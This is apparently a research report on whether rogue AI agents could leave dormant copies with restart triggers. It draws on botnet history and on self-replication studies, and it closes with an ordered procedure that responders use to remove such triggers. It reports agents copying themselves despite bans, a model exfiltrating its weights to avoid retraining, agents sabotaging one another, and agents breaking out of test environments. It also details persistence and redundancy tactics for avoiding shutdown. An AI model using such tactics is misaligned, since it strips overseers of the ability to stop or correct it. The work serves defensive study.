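The operators later abandoned Conficker, but the bots kept trying to contact their control servers. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (2012), about 6.5 million machines were infected when the working group cut off the botnet's control system, and 1.7 million were infected at the end of 2011. The worm was still spreading, mainly through weak or stolen passwords, although nobody was directing it. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infected machines after six years. They also estimated that the clean-up had been slower than the replacement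 of Windows XP computers, which suggests that many owners never removed the worm.

The Conficker worm kept running on the computers it infected, so its bots were not dormant. They were closer to a watcher program that keeps checking for a condition that is never met.

VPNFilter's loader also kept running after its operators lost control of the backup domain. *VPNFilter Two Years Later*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, looked for devices that were still infected more than two years after the seizure. SecurityWeek reports that 5,447 devices were still contacting the seized domain. Trend Micro then tested the loader's last resort by sending out the kind of network message it waits for, with the sinkhole's address in place of the operators' server. According to Vumetric's *Hundreds of Networks Still Host Devices Infected With VPNFilter Malware* (2021), 1,801 networks responded, and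 363 of them, about a fifth, connected to the sinkhole. Trend Micro warned that the others might still be infected, with a firewall blocking the connection.

Of all the botnet evidence, this test is the closest parallel to a planted trigger for a dormant AI copy. Hundreds of devices still responded to a condition that somebody had set years earlier. Cisco Talos's analysis shows that the loader checked the message's format but not who sent it. Researchers could therefore trigger it, and so could an automated program that knew the format. However, the sinkhole did not supply the main program, so the devices got no further than requesting it.

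### Networks that people rebuilt

Emotet infected Windows computers through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to those computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appear to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers in January 2021.

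The police then used Emotet's own automation against it. They replaced the malware on some of the servers with a file they had written, and the bots downloaded it during an update that Emotet's operators had already programmed. The file stopped the operators from communicating with the bots. The module that the police had distributed in January in effect contained a timed trigger, and it uninstalled Emotet across the network in April, according to Vumetric's *Emotet stages a comeback via Trickbot and spam* (2021).

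The Emotet takedown was unusually thorough. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* quotes a participant who said the team had found and taken all the operators' backups, and that recovery would be "very hard for them". Some Emotet emails still went out in the following weeks, but Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, describes them as remnants of the inactive system and saw nothing new until 15 November.

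The first sign of Emotet's return had come the evening before, at 9.26 p.m. UTC on 14 November 2021. Researchers at cyber.wtf (2021), a blog run by a subsidiary of the security company G DATA, saw a separate botnet, TrickBot, try to download an unfamiliar file. The file was a new version of Emotet, built 36 minutes earlier according to its timestamp. The new version disguised its code in much the same way as the old one, but encrypted its communications differently.

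Cisco Talos found that TrickBot's control servers had ordered infected machines to download and run Emotet. New spam followed, much of it disguised as replies to email conversations dating back to October 2020, and the operators quickly added control servers. According to G DATA (2021), Emotet's original network had apparently been destroyed for good. The people who revived Emotet therefore had not recovered the old bots. They seem to have kept the malware's source code and a store of stolen emails, and they had access to another botnet.

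TrickBot's role exposes a gap in the January operation. The police file cut each computer off from Emotet but left other malware in place, including malware that Emotet had installed. Eurojust lists TrickBot's operators among those who had benefited from Emotet. Some of the machines that helped Emotet return may therefore have been earlier Emotet victims, although none of these reports traces individual computers. Microsoft claimed to have taken TrickBot down in October 2020, but it too was back by July 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

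The changed encryption, new servers and new spam campaign make it very likely that people planned Emotet's return, even though timestamps can be forged and software can build and send files automatically.

Glupteba, a botnet of Windows computers, is a similar case in which more of the recovery was automated. Google disrupted it in December 2021, and it later became active again. If its bots lost their control server, they could read the address of a new one from transactions in Bitcoin's public ledger. Defenders can't delete those transactions. The bots could search the ledger without help, but somebody had to set up the new server and publish its address.

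Mirai could spread without its original operators once its source code appeared on a public forum on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers. The original group dominated in late September and early October, but newer ones overtook it in mid-October. In late November, attackers added a way to break into certain home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000 before falling to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

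Investigators identified Mirai's three creators, who later pleaded guilty. By then, unrelated groups were running their own versions. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai-based traffic was still the third most common type of network-layer attack recorded by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in the first quarter of 2025. In BADBOX 2.0, a more recent botnet of cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, some devices had malware on them before anyone bought them, so restoring the factory software could restore the malware too.

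| Botnet | What survived | What brought it back | Person or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, on a single device | The device's weakness, and other infected devices | Automatic scanning and installation | Machine |
| Mirai, as a family of botnets | Published source code | New groups building and running variants | People, with automatic spreading |
| VPNFilter, on a single device | A loader in the job scheduler | A reboot, after which the loader sought the main program | Machine, though a person often ordered the reboot |
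| VPNFilter, as a network | Thousands of loaders | No return in these reports; some loaders answered a test message | Researchers sent the test |
| Conficker, March 2009 | Bots that generated new addresses daily | Defenders' errors, then an update from the operators | Both |
| Conficker, after its operators left | Running bots that could still spread | It never stopped, but received no new instructions | Machine |
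| Emotet | Its operators or their associates, probably the source code, and TrickBot's bots | A new version sent through TrickBot | People |
| Glupteba | Bots with a fallback for finding servers | New control servers | People, with automatic searching |

### Did machines revive only single devices?

The table may show that automation revived single devices, while people revived whole networks. Emotet and Glupteba fit this well. Mirai does too, since its scanning bots reinfected rebooted devices but new operators ran its later botnets. Asghari and colleagues report that operators regularly find ways to reconnect to their bots after a takedown, and they describe one attempt to seize the GameoverZeus botnet as a tug of war between attackers and defenders.

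Conficker is the main exception. The worm kept infecting new machines without human help for years after its operators had gone, so automation kept an entire network in existence. It didn't make the network useful to its operators again, and arguably it revived nothing, since the bots had never stopped. But a botnet that spreads faster than people clean it up could recover from a partial clean-up in the same way.

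Mirai's early growth shows how quickly a botnet could regrow. After a two-hour scan from a single address, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours. If responders had cleaned most of those devices but left the reporting server and the installation program running, a few remaining bots could probably have rebuilt much of the network. Whether a return counts as the revival of a device or of a network depends partly on how many devices come back before anyone intervenes.

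Automation on the devices also had limits. Çetin and colleagues followed real customers whose devices had been infected with Mirai, and most were not infected again. VPNFilter's loaders could not obtain the main program from a sinkhole.

In these botnet revivals, machines repeated routines already in their code, and people supplied anything new. Conficker's bots could generate another day's list of names, and Mirai's could scan another address. When responders blocked those routines completely, somebody had to write a new version, set up a server or find another way to deliver the malware. In Emotet's case, the human contribution may have been modest compared with what followed. A few people built a file and issued a command, and TrickBot's machines carried it out.

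These cases are all well known, several of them because the botnet came back, so they can't establish what share of botnets return after a takedown and probably overstate it. They are more useful as evidence of how botnets return.

### How far the comparison with AI copies holds

The most obvious difference between botnet malware and an AI model is size. VPNFilter's loader normally expected a main program of at least 100,000 bytes. The Qwen model that Air and colleagues used is 119 gigabytes, about 1.2 million times that size. Over a 10-megabit connection, 100,000 bytes would transfer in less than a tenth of a second, while the model would take about 26 hours.

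Most of the botnets in the table came back because their software was delivered again. Mirai reinstalled itself from the network, Emotet arrived through TrickBot, and VPNFilter's loader downloaded whatever a reboot had removed. A large model that had to be delivered again would return slowly and conspicuously. It would do better to stay on the disk with a trigger to start it, which the Mirai file that survived the laboratory reboot lacked.

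Malware can also run on many kinds of device. Antonakakis and colleagues found versions of Mirai for several types of processor, and most of the infected devices they could identify were cameras, video recorders and home routers. None of these could hold a large model in memory. Even a botnet as big as Emotet might include few suitable machines. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 of the 1.6 million computers Emotet infected had enough GPU memory, 160 could hold the model.

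A smaller model that needs 3.5 gigabytes would run on many ordinary home computers, but it would be less capable, and the computer's owner might notice that the machine had become slow. Conficker could stay on a machine for six years partly because the machine's owner had little reason to look for it. A model running at full load would be harder to hide, although one that runs for an hour each month might go unnoticed.

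Botnets also cost their operators very little per machine, since the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Nearly a million Conficker bots were still running after six years without anyone funding them. At the earlier price of $6 an hour, keeping one model on two rented GPUs for six years would cost about $315,000. A dormant copy would need only its disk, but somebody would still have to pay $20 a month for it, or $1,440 over the same period.

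A rogue agent could use a victim's GPUs instead of renting its own, but GPU servers are expensive and their owners usually monitor them. Home routers run for years on old software with nobody managing them, which is much of the reason VPNFilter's loaders also lasted for years. Few machines that can run a large model are so neglected. Gaming computers may be the most likely exception, at least for models of moderate size.

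On all of these points, an agent that uses a hosted model is much closer to ordinary malware, because its files are small and it needs no GPU of its own. It also shares a botnet's central weakness, since revoking its key to the model has much the same effect as seizing a control server. As with Emotet, somebody could later revive the copies by giving them a new connection.

Malware follows fixed rules until someone changes it, but an AI agent may be able to change its approach once it is running, which would be an important advantage. After the working group had claimed a day's domain names, a Conficker bot could only try the next day's list. An agent that lost its usual server could look for another, and a sufficiently capable one might write new software, rent a machine or send its own phishing emails. People did this kind of work when Emotet returned. If an agent can do it, the finding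 that people revived whole networks would be much less reassuring.

The history of the Mirai botnet suggests that people might revive a rogue AI. If its weights and harness became public, unrelated groups could run and modify them long after responders had dealt with the original agent. Somebody would launch each of these versions deliberately, but the copies could then maintain themselves automatically.

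However, an agent cannot adapt while it is dormant. The part that waits would normally be a scheduler entry or a small script that follows fixed rules, as older malware does. Responders who understood those rules could use them, as the police did with Emotet's update routine and the FBI did with VPNFilter's backup domain. They might answer the script's network requests themselves, identify which machines hold copies and remove the weights before any model loads.

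## Whether a rogue agent could plant such triggers

Human programmers wrote the loaders and scheduled jobs that brought botnets back. To arrange for a dormant copy to return, a rogue agent would have to set up something similar itself while it was still running. Depending on where the copy was stored, it might need to:

1. set a scheduled job
2. make a model service restart on the machine where it already runs
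3. create a new deployment of a service while something is removing the old one
4. install a working copy on another machine, with a trigger that starts it again after a stop
5. do any of this without an instruction to do so

Researchers have tested agents' ability to copy themselves much more than their inclination to do so. In most of the experiments, a person told the agent to copy itself or gave it a task that more or less required it.

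### Scheduling a job

Any agent that can run commands on a computer can in principle add a line to a scheduler's table. The coding agent in Hive registered recurring jobs for itself. During the breach of Mexican government systems, Claude Code altered a script used by cron, though a human attacker told it to.

Agents also write their own watchers when a task seems to call for them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), several agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that tried to get their jobs through by contacting the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. The agents evidently found the programs easy to write, but a hidden trigger that sent requests this often would soon attract attention.

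RepliBench, an older set of tests, treated persistence as a skill in its own right. Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five leading models of the time. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the parts. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. That is a generous standard, since an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it, with a 52% chance. RepliBench also scored each skill separately, so it couldn't show whether one agent could carry out the whole sequence.

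### Keeping a service running on its own host

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that ran as services on a Kubernetes cluster. The instructions made each agent responsible for keeping its own workload within healthy limits and did not mention making copies. Each agent could read operating manuals and old logs and send commands to the cluster. When its workload rose too high, it had to notice the problem, check how many copies of its service were running, request more and confirm that the overload had ended.

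Each of the 13 model versions in the paper's main results had ten runs. Nine created at least one copy in every run, and the other four did so in at least seven. The models differed more in how many copies they made. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 in total, two per run, and never made more than the task needed, while Qwen-2.5-72b made 66 and exceeded the need in every run.

On a Kubernetes cluster, adding copies comes close to arranging a restart, because the agent raises the number of copies in the service's description and a controller then maintains that number. On an ordinary server, the agent would have to change a restart policy or add a start-up task, which this experiment didn't test. Either change is probably simpler than the installations that agents have completed in other studies.

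The researchers also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two runs instead of nine. When the instructions added that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed, it made copies in three runs. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can weaken its obedience, but a difference of one run in ten could easily be chance. The number of runs with too many copies rose from none to two, which is only slightly better evidence.

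According to the paper's text, the Claude models obeyed the ban completely. Its figures support this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stopped making copies. But they show Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten runs, both with the ban alone and with the added threat. So an operator can't assume that a written ban will stop an agent from copying itself, even when the model showed restraint without one.

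### Escaping a deployment that keeps shrinking

In a second test, an automated process kept reducing the number of copies of the agent's service to free up resources. Requesting more copies helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. To keep its service running, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process was not shrinking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives results for 21 model versions, again with ten runs each.

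| Model | Runs | Started a new copy | Created a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32b, two versions | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| The other 13 versions | 130 | 57 | 0 |

Agents started a new copy in 131 of the 210 runs (62%) but created a separate deployment in only 25 (12%). Many agents kept adding copies to the shrinking deployment. In one successful run, the agent raised the number of copies, found that the increase didn't last, and then created a second deployment from the same stored image.

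Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 40% to 89%, and zero successes are consistent with a rate of up to about 28%. The models are also old. The February 2026 report includes tests of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for other risks, but its results for this test cover only earlier models.

Several features of the test made the escape easier. The agent already had permission to create deployments, the image it needed was available, and the copies disappeared gradually, which gave the agent time to respond. It would not have that time if a responder stopped every copy at once. For the closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, a new copy was only another harness calling the same hosted model, so no weights moved.

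The instructions also told the agent that its main mission was to keep the service continuously available and that it must take "appropriate measures" if instances disappeared. A human engineer with the same instructions and permissions might well do what Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Zhang and colleagues accept that an escape does not by itself prove danger. They record it as a behaviour and judge the risk by how often an agent makes more copies than it needs and how many it makes.

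Even so, this test comes close to showing an agent planting a trigger. Once the second deployment exists, the cluster's controllers will normally replace any of its copies that stop. If a responder deleted the original deployment but missed the second, the cluster would still have a working description of the service, whether or not the agent intended this.

### Installing a copy on another machine

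In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that agents based on two open models could copy themselves when told to. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine. In a scenario called "shutdown avoidance", the agent had to detect an impending shutdown and copy itself first. Unlike a dead-man switch, this works only if the agent acts before the shutdown.

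The Fudan agents already had access to the system they copied themselves on, but Air and colleagues tested whether agents could break into one first. A single prompt told the agent to hack into a server, obtain its login details and install a full copy of a model and harness there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 29 of 36 (81%). Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%).

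These counts exclude the 4 runs in which Opus 4.6 refused and the 46 in which GPT-5.4 refused. Excluding refusals is reasonable for estimating what a rogue agent could do, since an agent already trying to copy itself would not refuse. But it would overstate how often an ordinary GPT-5.4 agent would obey such a request. With refusals included, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%.

The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model rather than themselves, while the Qwen agents copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. Making all three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

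The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and each stored login details where a real web application rarely would. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

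The study didn't include persistence among the eight steps it scored, so an agent could succeed even if its copy would disappear at the next reboot. Adding a start-up task should be much simpler than the rest of the work, and an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 could very probably do it if told to. This is an inference from related skills, since the study didn't measure it.

### Copies that the researchers' own software restarted

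One part of Air and colleagues' method bears directly on restarts. After an agent installed a working copy on a target machine, the researchers saved an image of the machine's files. They later loaded the image as a new machine and used the copy to attack another target. The copy was dormant in between, and in most runs the researchers' test software restored the machine and started the agent.

The restored copies usually worked well enough to resume the attack. In 114 runs from the first set of saved machines, every agent found its next target and 108 obtained login details, although only 10 produced another working copy. An agent can therefore install a copy that survives being stored and restarted, at least when somebody has written software to restart it. The researchers used images from successful installations, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary stored copy would start.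 They also don't show how well stored copies would work after months in storage.

Guan and colleagues built a worm whose agent arranged automatic restarts unprompted in two runs, which is the closest example of an agent setting the trigger itself. The worm attacks Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices, and uses captured machines to run an open-weight model. According to the researchers' lab website, CleverHans, machines with little computing power send queries to captured GPU machines. A restart on a weak machine would therefore only have to bring back a small program, which would be useless if responders had found all the GPU machines.

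Two runs show that agents sometimes make this choice, but not how often they would make it elsewhere. Scientific American reports that the researchers built the worm in an isolated virtual environment and did not disclose which freely available model they used. Keeping the model secret may hinder criminals, but it makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

None of these teams set out to test whether a trigger set by the agent would restart a copy that had been stopped and left dormant. Such a test would be easy to add to Air and colleagues' experiment. The researchers could tell the agent that the copy must survive a shutdown, switch off the target for a week, turn it back on and check whether the model answers.

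The chance that an agent could leave behind a copy that later restarts can only be estimated. Opus 4.6 installed a working copy 81% of the time, but on very easy targets. Suppose an agent matches that rate, adds a working start-up task in 90% of those cases, and the copy then gets through the rest of the restart chain half the time. The 90% and 50% figures are guesses. Under these assumptions, each attempt would have about a 36% chance of leaving a copy that later restarts, and ten independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of leaving at least one.

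The ten attempts would also not be independent, because instances of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of a shared project the same name. If one agent wrote a start-up task that failed after a reboot, many of the others might write it the same way. However, Air and colleagues found that their agents set up each copy with different folders and start-up scripts, so the similarity may not extend to long technical jobs.

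### Household devices and the argument over self-replication

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether AI agents could spread across cheap household devices without a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a network of eight rented machines that imitated Android devices, each with a maintenance connection deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, set up a working inference server on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the task without direction from GLM-5.2.

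GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each just to hold its weights. The test showed that a large model can install a small one on many machines if those machines are already accessible.

This arrangement could leave dormant copies behind. The large model could add a start-up task to each device, and the small models would stay on the devices after responders shut the large one down. But a small model that restarted alone probably could not spread further. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence.

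Small models did better at setting themselves up, which is the part most relevant to a restart. Qwen3.5-9B got an inference server working on eight of nine types of hardware. But setup would be extremely slow on cheap devices. Anthropic ran a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, at a combined 0.39 tokens a second. Anthropic estimated that at that speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up an inference server on a new device, which implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. A restart would avoid most of that work because the server would already be installed.

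Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, disputes how much Anthropic's tests showed. He points out in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the network was emulated and the break-in method was trivial. He also objects to the term "self-replicating", because a worm puts a complete copy of itself on every machine, whereas Anthropic split a model across several devices. He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each device would hold a small coordinating program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

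According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic acknowledges that captured devices could download weights from outside sources and that not every device would have to hold a model. Bailey expects a similar design. He also thinks self-replicating models are coming, so he and Anthropic disagree mainly about what these tests showed and how new the danger is. He is right about the tests, since no model in the network test installed itself.

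Bailey's version would be harder to clean up in one way, because a small coordinating program needs no GPU and could return after every reboot, as VPNFilter's loader did. But it depends on a model running somewhere else. If that model were also dormant, the program would need a way to start it, and the whole restart chain would apply.

Bailey also notes that Mirai already ran on many types of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. AI might take over that work, although he does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. An agent's written notes could help a little. Engadget reports that copies of a model in Anthropic's tests passed notes to their successors, which became better at setting up inference over time. A dormant copy could store such notes with its weights and use them to repair a faulty set-up when it restarts.

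Expert estimates of the timing differ less than headlines suggest. Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion weights could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, who runs the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Anthropic based its date on extending past gains on a general index of AI capability to one skill in a simplified test, so an error of six months either way would not be surprising.

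Hardware would still be a problem even if the projection proved right. Anthropic estimates that a network of more than two million captured devices could provide about as much computing power for running models as 40 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices would take a single agent around 6,300 years of continuous work, even at the fastest estimated rate of 28 hours per device. Thousands of agents could share that work, but they would still be much slower than an ordinary worm, which can infect tens of thousands of devices within minutes.

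### Acting without instructions

The clearest evidence of unprompted behaviour comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, based on something it had seen when customers used its models. Three agents running the same model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

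With every model, the agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and shut them down. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. One agent mentioned in its notes a rival's "watchdog", a program that checked which version of the service was running.

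The agents therefore set up watchers and automatic actions that nobody had requested. A looping script can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped, unless the system closes it at the same time. The agents' scripts protected their assigned work and did not restart stored models, but a script that checks for a rival program and stops it differs very little from one that checks for a missing model server and starts it.

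The newer models were much better at ending these conflicts. About 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to intervene. But in some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the 98% figure does not show that harm was rare.

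The results also don't show that behavior improves steadily with capability. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models often locked out rivals before resolving the conflict productively, and that models better at carrying out tasks could take forceful action more quickly. A more capable agent may clean up after itself more reliably, but it could also plant a trigger sooner if it decided its task required one.

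Evidence that agents copy themselves to survive is weaker. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. In the same tests, models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%, so the behaviour depended heavily on a situation the researchers had created.

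In two sets of incidents in 2026, agents went beyond a test, apparently without trying to preserve themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company running the tests left the internet connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded in August 2026 that those agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

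An agent that goes this far to complete a test might also leave a scheduled job behind if that would help. It is therefore easier to imagine an agent planting a trigger to finish an assigned task than purely to survive, especially since ordinary agent products already encourage agents to schedule their own work. Air and colleagues argue that the two motives could merge, because developers increasingly train agents for long tasks, and an agent does better at a long task if nobody shuts it down.

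Several experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade study, by Air and colleagues, were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting on their own. Air and colleagues discuss both possibilities and accept that a rogue agent faces additional obstacles, such as having to obtain its own weights. The researchers behind the Toronto-led worm, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, warn of "autonomous generative adversaries", but they too built a tool that a person would have to release first.

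In the critics' scenario, a criminal launches the agent and can tell it to make sure that its copies restart. The agent then needs the skill to plant triggers but not a motive of its own, which is the most uncertain requirement. Refusals would be a weak safeguard if the agent used an open-weight model. Canal told Engadget that EquiStamp and the research organisation FAR.AI had found that almost any method a person could find online would remove a model's safeguards. The restart would still be unattended if the trigger fired a year later, when the criminal was in prison or had forgotten about it.

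## How long triggers last and how responders remove them

Once responders have stopped the agent, nobody maintains the triggers it planted, so an expired password, an unpaid invoice or an update that breaks a job can disable them. Staff handle these problems for ordinary services, but an incidental trigger still lasts only as long as somebody wants the service it belongs to.

### What breaks an untended trigger

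Each link in the restart chain can fail for an ordinary reason, often one that has nothing to do with the copy.

| What happens | Effect on the restart | Can it recover with nobody's help? |
|---|---|---|
| A credential expires or somebody revokes it | The scheduler can't start the machine, or the copy starts but can't act | Only if a running agent finds another credential |
| Nobody pays the bill | The provider may refuse to start machines and later delete their disks | Perhaps, if an automatic payment goes through before the deletion |
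| The account closes | The schedule, machines and disks go together | No |
| The provider disables an idle schedule | The trigger stops, but the files remain | Usually not |
| Somebody deletes the storage | The trigger fires and finds no weights | Only if a backup restores them |
| Somebody rebuilds the machine | Local schedules and start-up tasks disappear | Only if the new image contains them |
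| An update changes the software | The server may fail to load the weights | Occasionally, if a later update fixes the fault |

Being switched off protects a copy from software updates, but its credentials keep getting older, and so does the payment card on the account.

Some providers publish time limits. GitHub automatically stops scheduled jobs in a public repository after 60 days without activity, according to its *Events that trigger workflows*. In an abandoned public project, a monthly job would run once or twice, and a job set for a date six months away would never run. In a busy project, other people's work would keep the schedule active. GitHub states this limit only for public repositories, so a trigger in a company's private repository might last much longer.

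GitHub's *Usage limits billing and administration* explains that schedules are off by default in a fork, which is a user's own copy of a public repository, so forking a project doesn't by itself add another active schedule. GitHub may also delay or drop scheduled jobs when many customers' jobs start at once, typically on the hour.

GitHub links each scheduled job to a user, often the person who last changed its schedule. If a company only removes a departing employee from its GitHub organisation, that employee's scheduled jobs keep running, so a responder who removes a compromised user this way might leave the user's triggers working. In companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, suspending or deleting the account stops the jobs. GitHub also notifies whoever last edited a scheduled job's timing about that job, so an employee whose account an agent had used might receive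 messages about an unfamiliar job.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of running

Storing a dormant copy for years costs little. At 10 cents per gigabyte a month, the rate assumed in the earlier examples, 119 gigabytes of disk space costs $11.90 a month, or about $143 a year. Storage that isn't attached to a machine is usually cheaper.

Running the copy costs far more than storing it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a reservation price of $5.191 an hour for one H100 in most US regions, though AWS planned to revise its prices in October 2026. Air and colleagues used this type of GPU for the 119-gigabyte Qwen model. Two H100s cost $10.38 an hour, so a month of storage costs about the same as running both for 69 minutes. Running both for a whole month would cost about $7,580, more than 600 times the storage bill.

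The actual price depends on which machines providers offer. AWS lists machines with one or eight H100s, but none with two. Its cheapest single machine with Nvidia GPUs that could hold the model has eight older A100s and costs $11.80 an hour, and the one with eight H100s costs $41.53. Air and colleagues found two H100s elsewhere for $5 to $8 an hour, and a single A100, which is enough for the smaller Qwen models, for $1 to $2 an hour.

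These prices have been rising. The machine with eight H100s cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025, according to an example on AWS's page, and the price has since gone up by 32%. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports that the increase on 1 July was the second that year. A balance of $1,000 would have bought almost 32 hours on that machine in March 2025, but now buys 24.

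AWS charges for a reservation in advance, so a trigger that relied on one would fail if the payment card had expired, even if the weights, schedule and start-up tasks were intact.

### Fifty copies and one account

An agent that expected some of its triggers to fail might set many. How much this would help depends on whether they can fail separately.

For illustration, give each trigger an 80% chance of surviving any given month. This figure is a guess. Half of such triggers would fail within about three months, and about 7% would last a year (0.8^12). If 50 copies each had their own trigger, and the triggers failed independently, the chance that at least one survived a year would be:

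1 − (1 − 0.8^12)^50 ≈ 97%

| Arrangement | At least one survives 1 year | At least one survives 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 7% | 0.5% |
| 50 copies that all depend on one account | At most 7% | At most 0.5% |
| 50 copies spread evenly over five accounts | At most 30% | At most 2% |
| 50 independent copies | 97% | 21% |

In the second and third rows, each account has the 80% chance of surviving each month. When an account closes, every trigger that depends on it fails, so adding copies to a single account cannot raise the one-year figure above 7%. Five accounts give at most 30%, however many copies they hold.

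Fifty copies are therefore much less robust if they share a weakness. Besides an account, they might share a payment card, a password or the key to a hosted model. They might also share a mistake, if an agent put the same faulty start-up script on every machine. Responders can disable many triggers most quickly by finding what they have in common, which may take far less work than finding each copy.

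Over longer periods, the durability of each trigger matters more than the number of triggers. If each trigger had an 80% chance of surviving each month, an agent would need about 750 independent triggers for a 97% chance that at least one survived two years. If the monthly chance were 90%, 50 triggers would be enough for a 98% chance.

The calculation treats all 50 triggers as equally fragile, which makes long survival look less likely than it may be. Suppose 45 of them each had a 78% chance of surviving a given month, and the other five, on stable machines that nobody touched, had a 98% chance. The average would still be 80%, but the chance that at least one lasted two years would be about 99% instead of 21%. VPNFilter's loaders lasted similarly on neglected routers, so any neglected machine that can run a large model deserves an early search.

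A working trigger doesn't guarantee a restart, because the weights might be gone or the GPUs might be busy when it fires. The table therefore overstates the chance that a copy would return.

### The order of removal

Responders will usually want to stop the rogue agent's running processes first. If an hourly schedule is still in place and they take 90 minutes to find it, the agent will have at least one chance to restart in the meantime. A controller could replace the agent within minutes. A safer order deals with the triggers first:

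1. **Remove schedules, start-up tasks and service descriptions.** This prevents the automation from restarting whatever responders stop next. If a master copy of a description exists elsewhere, such as in Git, they have to change that too.
2. **Stop the running processes.** With the known triggers gone, they should stay stopped.
3. **Revoke the identities and keys the agent used.** Otherwise an instance that responders missed could log in and create the schedules again. Revoking keys can't replace the first step, since a schedule in a cloud account may keep running after they change.
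4. **Replace affected machines from clean images.** This removes local triggers that nobody found. It comes after the keys because an intruder with a working key could break into the new machines as well.
5. **Search storage for the weights, harness and memory files.** This is usually the slowest step, and it can wait because files do nothing by themselves.

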